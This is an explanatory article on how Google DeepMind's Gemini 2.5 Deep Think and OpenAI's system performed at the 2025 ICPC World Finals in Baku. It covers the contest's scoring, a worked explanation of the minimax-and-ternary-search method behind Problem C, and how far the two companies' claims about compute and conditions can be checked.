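# Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

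## The contest, its scoring and Gemini's score

On 17 September 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of the 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The final took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September, and Gemini's score would have ranked second among the 139 university teams. Gemini solved Problem C, which no university team did. Lin and Cheng (2025), who led the project, give the company's account in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. OpenAI reported solving all 12 of the same problems, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

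### How the contest works

The ICPC is a yearly programming competition for university students. It dates back to 1970, and it held its first championship round in 1977 and its 49th World Finals in Baku. Teams of three qualify through regional contests, which draw entrants from nearly 3,000 universities in more than 100 countries. Each university may send only one team to the final, and a student may compete in at most two finals.

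Each team at the final has five hours and one computer to solve a set of problems, of which there were 12 in 2025. Each problem describes a computing task, and the team has to write a program that carries it out for any valid input. The judges run the program on hidden tests, with a time limit for each test and a memory limit of 2 gigabytes. They accept it only if it passes every test, and they give no partial credit. If they reject it, they tell the team only whether it gave a wrong answer, crashed, ran too long or did not compile. Most of the difficulty is in finding a method fast enough for the largest inputs, since a program that tries every possibility will usually run out of time.

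Because each team shares a single computer, two students work on paper while the third types, and a team can run out of keyboard time before it has coded every solution it has found. Arizona State University's *ASU’s ICPC team closes World Finals with Highest Honors* describes one of its students still typing with less than two minutes left while his teammates checked the code over his shoulder. The team had also worked out a solution to a tenth problem but had no time to write it.

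The ICPC rules rank teams by the number of problems they solve and break ties by penalty time. For each solved problem, a team's penalty time increases by the number of minutes from the start of the contest to its accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected attempt at that problem. Code that fails to compile adds no penalty, and neither do failed attempts at a problem the team never solves.

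The University of Tokyo's row on the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows how the scoring works. Tokyo solved ten problems, at minutes 17, 25, 34, 66, 72, 95, 126, 184, 206 and 271, which add up to 1,096. Nine solutions passed at the first attempt. The solution to Problem J passed at the second, and the rejected attempt added 20 minutes, bringing the penalty time to 1,116 minutes.

In 2025 the top four teams won gold medals, the next four silver and the next four bronze. In DeepMind's announcement, "gold-medal level" means a score that would have placed among the top four. The AI systems were not ranked and won no medals.

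### The system that competed

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code and can generate both. Deep Think is a mode that runs Gemini as a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. It explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Its training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Programming problems suit this method because a computer can check the solutions.

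Running many long lines of reasoning takes a lot of computing power while the model is answering. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. The contest version of Deep Think was stronger than the version sold to the public, which Lin and Cheng describe as "lightweight".

Another advanced version of Deep Think had already reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the olympiad's six problems, enough for silver (Google DeepMind, 2025).

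### Ten problems in 677 minutes

Gemini worked remotely on the same problems as the teams, with the same five-hour limit, and started 10 minutes after them. According to Lin and Cheng, it solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a combined time of 677 minutes. It did not solve the other two, B and G.

Only three teams solved ten or more problems. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 and a penalty time of 1,478 minutes. The University of Tokyo came second with ten and 1,116 minutes, and Beijing Jiaotong University third with ten and 1,425. Gemini would have placed second, with ten and 677 minutes. Tsinghua University took fourth place, the last gold medal, with nine problems and 865 minutes. Even without Problem C, Gemini would have finished ahead of Tsinghua, with nine problems and less than 677 minutes.

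Lin and Cheng do not state whether the 677 minutes include penalties for rejected attempts, or whether they are counted from the teams' start or from Gemini's, ten minutes later. On Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, a commenter under a post by jonathanirvings wrote that Gemini made 17 submissions for the ten problems. The commenter took the number from social media posts, and Lin and Cheng do not give a count. If the number is right, Gemini had at most seven rejected attempts on the problems it solved, for a penalty of at most 140 minutes.

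Gemini's total of 677 minutes probably includes some penalties, or is counted from the teams' start, or both. According to the published times, Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, seven others within 45 minutes and the last two within three hours. Those times add up to at most 705 minutes, so a total of 677 with nothing added would mean that nearly all ten solutions came close to the latest possible time, which seems unlikely.

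Gemini would rank second however the 677 minutes are interpreted. At worst, that total leaves out 140 minutes for seven rejected submissions and 100 minutes for the ten-minute delay on each of ten problems. Adding both gives 917 minutes, still well under Tokyo's 1,116. Gemini would not rank first under any interpretation, because St. Petersburg solved one more problem.

Gemini's early pace was much faster than the students'. At minute 45 no team had more than four accepted solutions, and all 139 teams together had solved only five different problems (D, F, I, J and L). Gemini's first eight must therefore have included at least two from A, E, H and K, and no team solved any of those four before minute 69. It is hard to tell from the solving times how much of this lead reflects better problem-solving, because three people sharing one keyboard cannot write several programs at once.

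Lin and Cheng report that, in internal studies, a similar version of Gemini also reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals. This is weaker evidence than the Baku run because those problems had been public for a year or more and Lin and Cheng give no scores for either year.

### What the teams found hard

The table's problem names come from the ICPC (2025), and its totals come from the final scoreboard. "First solved" is the minute of the earliest accepted solution by any team.

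| Problem | Submissions by teams | Teams that solved it | First solved (minute) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Askewed Reasoning | 130 | 45 | 73 | Solved |
| B. Blackboard Game | 72 | 8 | 53 | Not solved |
| C. Bride of Pipe Stream | 4 | 0 | – | Solved |
| D. Buggy Rover | 170 | 138 | 14 | Solved |
| E. Delivery | 74 | 20 | 113 | Solved |
| F. Herding Cats | 273 | 135 | 17 | Solved |
| G. Lava Moat | 31 | 2 | 270 | Not solved |
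| H. Score Values | 278 | 66 | 71 | Solved |
| I. Slot Machine | 211 | 135 | 23 | Solved |
| J. Stacking Cups | 287 | 128 | 35 | Solved |
| K. Treasure Map | 154 | 72 | 69 | Solved |
| L. Walking on Sunshine | 193 | 138 | 6 | Solved |

Five of the problems (D, F, I, J and L) were within reach of almost every team, and 128 of the 139 teams solved at least five problems. Four more (A, E, H and K) separated the strong teams from the rest. Only the top three teams solved more than nine problems. The next fourteen teams solved nine each, and twelve of them solved the nine listed above. The other two, Seoul National University and Arizona State, solved B instead of E. Gemini solved ten problems, the same nine as those twelve teams plus Problem C.

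Because of this tie, speed decided nine of the twelve medals. Tsinghua took gold with 865 minutes and Peking University silver with 887, a gap of about the penalty for one rejected attempt. Saratov State University won the last bronze with 1,191 minutes, while the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with 1,199, won no medal. Arizona State University also solved nine problems and came seventeenth.

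On the evening of the contest, chenjb (2025), who admitted to not having read the problems, called the tie a failure of the problem set in *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset*. According to chenjb, a final meant to pick out the world's twelve best teams should separate them by the problems they can solve, and the judges had misjudged either the problems or the teams. Others in the online discussion replied that chance alone can produce such a tie, even in a well-calibrated set.

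One of the judges in that discussion partly conceded the point. The judge had wanted the problem set to produce a clear winner and clear cutoffs below the gold and bronze medals, and said that it had produced a clear winner and a nearly clear gold cutoff, but not a clear bronze one. The judge still preferred this set to those of earlier years, when hardly any teams tried the hardest problem and the title went to the team that was fastest on the medium-difficulty ones.

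The ICPC has since extended silver medals to tenth place and bronze to twentieth in its rules for the 2026 finals. Under those rules, all fourteen of the tied teams in Baku would have won medals, though speed would still have determined which colour.

### The two problems Gemini missed

Problem B was hard for the teams in Baku, although some press coverage described it as easy for people. Of the 139 teams, 26 attempted it and eight solved it. St. Petersburg was first, at minute 53, and the next team solved it more than an hour and a half later. ETH Zürich tried 13 times and Shanghai University 11 times, and both failed. The judge said that the selection committee had considered B about as hard as E, which 20 teams solved, so B turned out harder than expected.

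In the problem, two players start with the numbers from 1 to *n* on a blackboard, and the first player circles any even number. The players then take turns picking a number that equals the circled one multiplied or divided by a prime, erasing the old number and circling the new one. A player who cannot move loses. Given *n*, the program must decide whether to go first or second and, if first, which number to circle.

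A known result about games of this kind helps solve the problem. Two numbers are neighbours if one is a prime times the other. We pair off as many neighbours as possible, using each number at most once. If this leaves an even number without a partner, the first player can win by circling it and then answering each move with the partner of the number the opponent just circled. The opponent can never reach a second number without a partner, because re-pairing the numbers along the path of play would then give an extra pair, and the pairing was already as large as possible. So the first player always has a reply, and the opponent runs out of moves first. If no largest pairing leaves out an even number, the second player can win by the same reasoning.

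Computing such pairings directly is practical for small *n* but slow for large *n*, so a team needed a general rule. According to the judge, most accepted programs opened with 2*p*, where *p* is a prime between *n*/4 and *n*/3. A team could prove that this opening wins, or it could solve small cases by computer and guess the rule from the pattern. One contestant disliked the problem because such experiments tie up the team's only computer, but the judge considered finding patterns a fair skill to test. The judge asked two of the successful teams, St. Petersburg and Brigham Young University, and both had found the strategy by reasoning.

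This makes Gemini's failure on B somewhat surprising. Lin and Cheng write that several copies of Gemini worked on each problem and could run code as they went. Experiments on small cases should therefore have been much easier for Gemini than for the students. Lin and Cheng do not discuss what went wrong.

Problem G, Lava Moat, was hard for everybody. It is mainly a plane geometry problem, and contestants complained about its many special cases. The judge considered G and C the two "boss" problems of the set, and agreed with a critic that having geometry in both was a weakness. Seven teams submitted 31 attempts at G. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made 16 of them, all unsuccessful. The National University of Singapore solved it on its first try at minute 270, but solved only seven other problems and finished 25th.

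The other success came from St. Petersburg, on its third attempt, two minutes before the contest ended. Without it, the team would have had ten problems and a penalty time of 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won the championship by 24 minutes. Gemini would then have tied the best human score of ten problems, and its penalty time of 677 minutes would have put it first.

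## Problem C, which Gemini solved and no university team did

In Problem C, "Bride of Pipe Stream", contestants must work out how to distribute a liquid among reservoirs at the bottom of a network of ducts. A working program takes only about a hundred lines, so almost all the difficulty is in finding the method.

### The task

All the liquid enters at the highest of a set of stations. Each station has one or more ducts leading out, and gates that can split the flow between them in any proportion. Each duct carries its flow down to lower stations or reservoirs in fixed percentages, and some of the liquid may leak away. The program must maximize the share of the liquid that reaches the worst-supplied reservoir, and print that share as a percentage.

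*ICPC 2025*, a page in a personal online archive of contest solutions, reproduces the full problem statement. A network can have up to 10,000 stations and 20,000 ducts, with up to ten outlets per duct, but at most three reservoirs. The answer must be correct to within a millionth of a percentage point, and the program has 12 seconds for each test.

The statement's first sample is small enough to solve by hand. Station 1 has two ducts. Duct 1 sends 80% of its flow to reservoir 3 and 10% to reservoir 4, and loses the rest. Duct 2 sends 30% to reservoir 4 and 40% to station 2, which passes everything on to reservoir 5. The only decision is what share *a* of the liquid to send down duct 1. The reservoirs then receive:

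- reservoir 3: 0.8*a*
- reservoir 4: 0.1*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 − 0.2*a*
- reservoir 5: 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 − 0.4*a*

Raising *a* gives reservoir 3 more and the other two less. The best value is *a* = 0.3, where reservoirs 3 and 4 get 24% each and reservoir 5 gets 28%, so the answer is 24%.

The setting that wastes the least liquid is not always the best. In the problem statement's other sample, the best setting sends two-sevenths of the liquid down a duct that loses half of it, because the only duct without losses delivers more to one of the two reservoirs than to the other.

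A large network may involve thousands of these decisions, and each one changes how much liquid reaches the stations below. The task is a linear program, which means maximising a quantity subject to constraints that are all simple sums. General methods for solving linear programs are a poor fit here. The textbook version of the best-known one, the simplex method, keeps a table with a row for every station and a column for every duct. For the largest network allowed, the table holds 200 million numbers and takes up about 1.6 of the 2 gigabytes of memory available, and the method may have to rewrite it thousands of times. Professional solvers are much more efficient, but a team would have to write one from scratch.

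### Gemini's priority values

Lin and Cheng write that Gemini's solution starts by giving each reservoir a "priority value", a weight for how much that reservoir matters compared with the others. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so multiplying each reservoir's share by its weight and adding the results gives a weighted average of the shares. The program maximises this average, which is much easier than maximising the smallest share directly.

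It does so by dynamic programming, a technique that solves the parts of a problem in order and stores each answer for later use. The program works from the lowest station up:

1. A unit of liquid in a reservoir is worth that reservoir's priority value.
2. A unit of liquid entering a duct is worth the sum, over the duct's outlets, of the percentage going to each outlet times the worth of a unit there. Leaked liquid is worth nothing.
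3. A unit of liquid at a station is worth as much as it would be in the station's best duct. Splitting the flow cannot improve on sending all of it that way.

The gates can be set in infinitely many ways, but with fixed weights the program only has to pick one duct at each station. Ducts only lead downwards, so the program can compute the worth of everything below a station before reaching it. The worth at station 1 is the best possible weighted average.

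In the sample, equal weights of one third make duct 1 worth (0.8 + 0.1)/3, or 30%, and duct 2 worth (0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 23.3%. The best weighted average is therefore 30%. This is an upper bound on the answer, because the smallest of several numbers can never exceed their weighted average. The answer itself is lower, because the only setting that averages 30% sends everything down duct 1 and leaves reservoir 5 empty.

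Other weights give other upper bounds:

| Weights for reservoirs 3, 4 and 5 | Worth of duct 1 | Worth of duct 2 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30% | 23.3% | 30% |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 24% | 24% | 24% |

The weights 0.2, 0.8 and 0 give exactly 24%. No weights can give less, because the gates can deliver 24% to every reservoir. Reservoir 5 has weight zero because it gets more than 24% at the best setting. The other two weights make the ducts equally good.

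### Why the lowest upper bound is the answer

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that the lowest upper bound equals the answer in every network. The theorem applies to games between two opponents. Here, one player sets the gates and wants a high weighted average, while the other picks the weights and wants a low one. If the gate player moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst-supplied reservoir, so the gate player has to make the smallest share as large as possible, which is the original problem. If the opponent moves first, the gate player responds with the best setting for the chosen weights, so the opponent picks the weights with the lowest upper bound. By the theorem, both orders give the same result.

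The theorem requires the set of achievable outcomes to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. The ducts meet this condition. If half the liquid runs under one setting and half under another, each reservoir gets the average of its two shares, and a single setting can reproduce the combined flow in every duct.

The archive's author justifies this step by averaging the gate settings at each station, which does not work in general. Suppose a reservoir gets all the liquid when two gates in a row are open and none when both are shut. Averaging those settings leaves both gates half open, so the reservoir gets a quarter of the liquid, but the average of the two flows is half. The right approach is to average the flows in the ducts and then work out the gate settings from them. The author's conclusion and the method built on it are still correct.

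### Finding the right weights

The remaining step is to search for the weights that give the lowest upper bound. For any fixed choice of one duct per station, the graph of the weighted average against the weights is a straight line, or a plane if there are three reservoirs. The upper bound at each point is the highest of these lines or planes, so its graph is a bowl with flat sides. A search can't get stuck partway down, because any local minimum is also the global minimum.

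Gemini used ternary search, which compares two points inside an interval and discards the part that cannot contain the minimum. In the two-reservoir sample, the first reservoir has weight *t* and the second has weight 1 − *t*. The upper bound is 53.3% at *t* = 1/3 and 46.7% at *t* = 2/3. Since the bound is lower at 2/3, its minimum cannot lie to the left of 1/3, so the search discards that third of the interval. Repeating this leads to *t* = 6/7 and the correct answer, about 42.86%.

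With three reservoirs, the program has to choose only two weights, because the third follows from them. It runs one ternary search inside another. For each value of one weight that the outer search tries, the inner search finds the best value of the other.

This is fast enough for the time limit. Each step keeps two thirds of the interval, so about 50 steps give the required precision. Each step needs two evaluations, so a single search needs about 100 and the nested pair about 10,000. Each evaluation goes through at most 200,000 duct outlets, so the total is roughly two billion multiplications and additions. A compiled program should do that in a few seconds. The archive author's program uses a slightly more efficient search that needs about 6,700 evaluations.

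A fourth reservoir would multiply the work by another hundred and raise the running time to several minutes. The limit of three was therefore a possible clue for contestants, since a general method for linear programs would hardly need such a limit.

The method finds the best percentage but not the gate settings that achieve it. At the weights 0.2, 0.8 and 0, two ducts are equally good, and the dynamic programming step selects only one, which would leave a reservoir empty. This does not matter in the contest, because the solution only has to output the percentage.

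### The four human attempts

Four teams each submitted one program for Problem C, and the judges rejected all four. The ICPC scoreboard lists the teams as Beijing Jiaotong University (3rd), Tsinghua University (4th), the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City (32nd) and the University of Belgrade (78th). In the discussion under chenjb's post, one of the judges described the submissions for C as "pretty reasonable", although a team could submit a long shot near the end because there was no penalty for problems left unsolved.

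The teams had a strong incentive to solve Problem C. Any one of the fourteen teams tied on nine problems would have won a gold medal by also solving it, and Beijing Jiaotong would have moved from third place to second.

A commenter on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, suggested that the students had run out of time, citing a former contestant's remark that every final includes one "time sink", which sensible teams leave until last. Lack of time probably explains why most teams never tried C, but it is less convincing for the strongest ones. Tsinghua had its ninth problem accepted at minute 174 and Peking University at minute 183, which left each team about two hours for B, C and G. Tsinghua then made one failed attempt at C and one at G, and Peking submitted nothing more. The scoreboard does not show how much of that time either team spent on C.

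Gemini solved Problem C in under half an hour. This is hard to compare with the teams' efforts because Gemini could work on every problem at once, while the teams began with the easier problems and may not have looked closely at C until much later.

Strong programmers also attempted the problem set in an online mirror of the contest. A commenter under chenjb's post reported that a team of three well-known competitors, Petr, ksun48 and Radewoosh (their usernames), solved nine problems in five hours. The commenter did not say which nine, but they may well have been the same ones that most of the tied teams in Baku solved, which did not include C.

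### How new the solution was

Lin and Cheng call Gemini's use of priority values a "clever insight" and write that such contests require novel solutions to problems never seen before. Problem C does seem to have been new. One judge's summary of the contestants' complaints included a similar earlier problem for K but none for C, though few contestants had studied C closely.

The techniques were already known. Dynamic programming and ternary search are standard tools any finalist would know. The minimax theorem is less common in programming contests but does come up. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, published a solution to one of its own problems that states the theorem and justifies it by linear programming. Replacing the hard goal of maximising the smallest value with a weighted sum is also common in optimisation. The hard part of Problem C is seeing that these tools fit together, because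 the story about ducts and reservoirs doesn't mention weights or games.

The judges had essentially the same idea in geometric form. One of them wrote that the main point of C was "things like finding the normal to a plane in 3D", where the normal is the direction at right angles to the plane. The three shares from each gate setting are the coordinates of a point in space, and all the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. In the sample, the solid shrinks to a line segment between (80, 10, 0) and (0, 30, 40), the results of using each duct alone. Gemini's weights are the normal to a plane that touches the solid at the best point. For the sample, the normal is (0.2, 0.8, 0) and the plane contains the whole segment, so both ducts score 24%.

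Gemini therefore rediscovered an idea that the problem's designers already had, and implemented it in a way that is easier to program, because the nested search doesn't have to construct a plane or handle the special cases that make three-dimensional geometry error-prone. The archive's solution follows the same plan as Gemini's, but it is poor evidence that people find the idea easily, because the page dates from April 2026, seven months after Lin and Cheng published their description.

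Lin and Cheng describe only the finished method, so it is unclear how Gemini arrived at it or how many false starts it made. Google DeepMind also published Gemini's programs. A Hacker News commenter who had reached the finals of two other major programming contests looked briefly at a few of them and was struck by how cleanly the ideas were expressed. The commenter thought this might come from having a large set of tricks for each kind of subproblem. That explanation would fit Problem C well, though the commenter did not mention that problem.

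The judge's remarks about earlier finals suggest that it is not unusual for a final to include a problem that no team solves. It was unusual that an AI system, Gemini, solved such a problem during the contest in Baku. OpenAI's system also solved C.

Problems that are hard for people are also not always hard for language models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a later model solved ten of the same twelve problems, generating up to 1,000 programs for each. Since it missed only two, it must have solved at least one of B, C and G, the three that nearly every team failed to solve. Yet it needed more than 100 submissions for Problem I, which all but four teams solved.

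## OpenAI's perfect score and the conditions each system worked under

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in Baku, including the two that Gemini missed. It got 11 right on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025). No university team solved more than 11, so OpenAI would have ranked first regardless of penalty time.

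### How OpenAI's system chose its answers

GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions. The experimental model also chose which programs to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model wrote the one for the last problem.

Some coverage, such as VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025), credited GPT-5 with the perfect score. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and it might have solved fewer alone, because a stronger model was picking out its best programs.

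Choosing well which programs to submit can raise a score considerably. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested this on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils that gives partial credit and allows 50 submissions per problem. They had one model write 5,000 programs for each part of each problem. Submitting programs at random scored 300 points out of 600. Using the same pool, they then grouped programs that behaved alike, had the model compare the groups in pairs, and submitted programs from the groups that won most often. This scored 447 points, enough for gold.

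Rohaninejad's statement does not name the hardest problem, but it was not Problem C. A commenter under jonathanirvings's Codeforces post found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had solved C before L, one of the easiest problems for the students, so C cannot have been the last problem solved. The last was most likely G, which only two teams solved. B is the other candidate.

It follows that GPT-5 wrote the accepted program for C and that the program passed on the first submission. A model already available to the public had solved the problem that no team solved, although it may have had far more computing power in the contest than a customer would get. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the public version could solve C.

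Ahmed El-Kishky, a research lead at OpenAI, said in an interview that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*). This is compatible with a solution on the ninth submission if GPT-5 made the first seven submissions and the experimental model made the last two, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### How Gemini's system worked

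Gemini's contest system used several agents, copies of the model that can use software tools. Lin and Cheng write that each agent proposed its own solution and ran code and tests in a terminal. The agents then revised their solutions based on all the attempts so far, so one agent could build on another's partial success or avoid its mistake.

Running code is particularly useful in this kind of contest. A common technique, which students also use, is to write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, run both programs on thousands of small random inputs, and look for a case where their outputs differ. Lin and Cheng do not say whether Gemini's agents did this, or how many programs the agents discarded before each submission.

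Lin and Cheng attribute the result to advances in several stages of training, including new reinforcement learning techniques. They trained Gemini on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced, but they do not describe the method. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) documents a training run of this general kind at the chip company NVIDIA. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

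This method has a weakness on hard problems. If all 16 programs fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it learns only from problems it can already solve some of the time. Anyone training a model on extremely hard problems has to deal with this, and DeepMind has not explained how it did so.

The two companies differ on how far they specialised their systems. The Guardian reported that Gemini was a general-purpose model specially trained on hard coding, mathematics and reasoning problems. Lin and Cheng refer to a "Gemini Deep Think for ICPC" and thank six competitive programming experts for their insights. OpenAI said it had not trained a model specifically for the ICPC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, the same models had already reached gold level at the mathematical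 olympiad and the IOI, which supports the company's description of them as general-purpose.

The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's statement does not rule out training the model on thousands of old contest problems without training it for any one contest.

OpenAI also said that it used no "bespoke test-time harness". A harness is the software around a model that organises its attempts, for example by testing and sorting candidate programs. Samadi and colleagues recount that OpenAI's system for the 2024 IOI generated up to 10,000 solutions per problem and filtered them with clustering and hand-designed rules. In Baku, OpenAI instead used two models, one of which chose between their answers. That is still a kind of harness, so the claim is best read as meaning that OpenAI built nothing specially for this contest.

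### The two runs compared

| | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Place | On site in Baku, in a separate AI track | Remote |
| Start | Not stated; five-hour limit | Ten minutes after the teams; five-hour limit |
| Judging | The ICPC's on-site judging system, at the same time as the teams | Online, under ICPC rules; the ICPC confirmed the accepted solutions |
| Code execution | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes, in terminals |
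| Internet access | None, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
| Contest-specific training | None, according to OpenAI | Trained on very hard coding problems; any ICPC-specific training not stated |
| Submissions | 20 for 12 problems | 17 for ten problems, according to a Codeforces commenter |
| Problems solved | 12 | 10 |
| Computing power | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

"On site" probably refers to OpenAI's staff and its connection to the judges, since the models almost certainly ran in a data centre elsewhere. El-Kishky said a small team travelled to Azerbaijan and had done a dry run a week earlier.

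If OpenAI's hardest problem was B or G, its system needed ten submissions for the ten problems that both systems solved, while Gemini needed 17. The University of Tokyo needed 11 for the ten it solved. A high first-time success rate can come from better reasoning or from more testing before each submission, and the counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

A commenter on Codeforces suggested that a system could submit thousands of programs to work out what the hidden tests contained. Another replied that ICPC verdicts do not show which test failed and that both systems had made few submissions, which makes this form of cheating very unlikely.

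ICPC scoring would not have prevented a system from guessing much more often, because penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems. The model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* needed more than 100 submissions each for Problems A and I. Those rejections would have added at least 4,000 penalty minutes, but it solved ten problems and would still have placed fourth and won gold.

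### What outsiders could check

The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted programs were complete and accepted. Lin and Cheng add at the end of their announcement that the ICPC's review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. The ICPC therefore did not confirm how many machines Gemini ran on, whether it had internet access, or whether anyone at Google helped it.

Both companies published their programs, so anyone can read and run them, which is a good way to check whether they are correct. But a finished program doesn't show how long the system took to find it or what else the system tried first. Two Codeforces commenters, neither with direct evidence, drew opposite conclusions from the companies' announcements. One guessed that DeepMind's staff had worked on the problems with Gemini's help while OpenAI's system was fully automatic, and the other concluded the reverse.

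The ICPC's page about OpenAI's run, which commenters on Codeforces quoted, describes the run as taking place "under ICPC oversight". One commenter wondered what that oversight had involved. OpenAI's statement covers how the judges handled its submissions but does not mention any inspection of the models.

According to the same commenters, the page also mentions a "special AI test environment" that the ICPC added to its judging system, and describes OpenAI as "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim, reported by The Decoder, that it competed under the same conditions as the students. The wording doesn't confirm one commenter's suspicion that OpenAI had arranged better conditions for itself than DeepMind had. The restrictive environment is presumably the one the students worked in, with one computer per team, and Gemini, running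 remotely on Google's servers, was free of that limit too.

DeepMind's claim that Gemini reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 finals is even harder to check. Lin and Cheng add that Gemini did "as well as the world's top 20 competitive coders" on those finals. They do not explain how they made that comparison, and ICPC results rank teams rather than individuals.

Lin and Cheng also do not say how many times they ran each test, or whether Gemini's training data contained those problems or their solutions. To avoid this overlap when they tested their models on the Baku problems in 2026, Ficek and colleagues removed those problems from the data they used to specialise the models. DeepMind may have done something similar.

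### Undisclosed computing power

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked how much computing power Gemini's result had required. Google would not say, according to the Guardian. OpenAI has not given a figure either. A month after the final, Samadi and colleagues complained that the companies behind such results provide "little to no detail" about test-time compute.

The missing figure matters because a model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Ficek and colleagues measured this on the Baku problems. When their larger model wrote a single program for each problem, it solved about seven of the 12 on average. When it wrote up to 200 programs per problem and submitted ten of them, it averaged 9.0, equal to the number the last gold medallist solved. A second round, in which the model could learn from the rejections, raised the average to 9.6, a total gain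 larger than the two-problem gap between OpenAI and Google.

Those runs used more submissions as well as more computing power. The experiment by Samadi and colleagues separates the two because it kept the limit at 50 submissions per problem. As the number of programs written for each part of a problem rose from 50 to 5,000, the score rose from 332 to 447. A spectator who saw only the submissions could have told these runs apart only by their scores.

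But extra computing power does not raise scores indefinitely. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the larger model's average stayed at 9.6 through three more rounds. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI could have turned a weak model into a gold-level one just by running it longer.

Developers can disclose the hardware they use even in a live contest. Ficek and colleagues reported that the system they ran during the 2026 IOI used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips at once. They described the result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but cautioned that the resources were not equal. That description also fits both runs in Baku.

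### What "the same rules" means

The AI systems had the same problems, five-hour limit and standard for an accepted solution as the students, and both companies stress that the rules were the same. But each student team had a single computer and had to decide which problems to leave for later. An AI system can avoid that decision by running separate copies on every problem from the start.

OpenAI's system probably worked on several problems in parallel. The commenter who found it suspicious that the system solved C before L had assumed that it took the problems one at a time. Another pointed out that separate copies working in parallel would explain both the odd order and why the submission times were so close together.

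Working on problems in parallel greatly reduces penalty time. Suppose a team needs half an hour of computer time for each of ten problems. It finishes the first at minute 30 and the last at minute 300, for a total penalty of 1,650 minutes. A system that works at the same speed but on all ten problems at once finishes them all at minute 30, for a total of 300. Gemini's lead over Tokyo in penalty time was much smaller than this 1,350-minute difference, so the lead alone does not show that Gemini solved individual problems faster than the students.

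The number of problems solved is a fairer measure, though the shared computer affects that too. If each contestant had had a computer, several of the teams that solved nine problems might have solved ten, as Arizona State's team nearly did. They would have been less likely to solve Problem C, which even strong teams with time left failed to solve.

### How far 12 against 10 ranks the companies

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems without any human solutions, which weakens one of the conclusions Lin and Cheng draw from the contest. They point out that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all 12, since people solved B and G and Gemini solved C, and they present this as a sign of how well AI can complement human experts.

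Only problems B and G separate the two systems, because both solved the other ten. If the systems were equally strong, and either was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two problems, OpenAI's would have solved both a quarter of the time. A single system's score also varies by chance between runs. Ficek and colleagues report an average of 9.6 problems over five runs, so their system must have solved ten or more in some runs and nine or fewer in others.

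OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first try, while Gemini, if the commenter's count is correct, had seven submissions rejected on the ten problems it solved. That difference makes luck a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's higher score, and OpenAI probably had the stronger system in Baku.

OpenAI's perfect score does not establish that it had the stronger model. OpenAI combined two models, one of them unreleased, and Google used a more powerful version of Deep Think than the one it sold. Only the companies know how much computing power each system used. If OpenAI used ten times as much as Google on each problem, the extra attempts could account for the whole gap, but if it used the same amount or less, its models were clearly ahead on this kind of problem.

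## What the result means for forecasts of automated coding

Quoc Le, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that Gemini's result was comparable to Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 and AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016. He thought it was even more important, because programming is closer to the real world than a board game, and he expected the result to carry over to science and engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that such claims seemed overblown, and that Deep Blue had had almost no effect on applied AI. But he said that an ICPC solution has to pass the judges' tests, so the result might show progress towards AI that writes reliable code.

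OpenAI's El-Kishky took a more modest view than Le. In a podcast interview reported by Crouse, he described contests as a way to measure progress and "not really an end goal". He said OpenAI's goal was agents that can work independently for days, weeks or months.

### Contest programming before Baku

In about three and a half years, AI systems went from the middle of the field to the top in programming contests. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for each problem and submitted ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that it ranked on average in the top 54.3% across ten Codeforces contests, slightly below the median participant.

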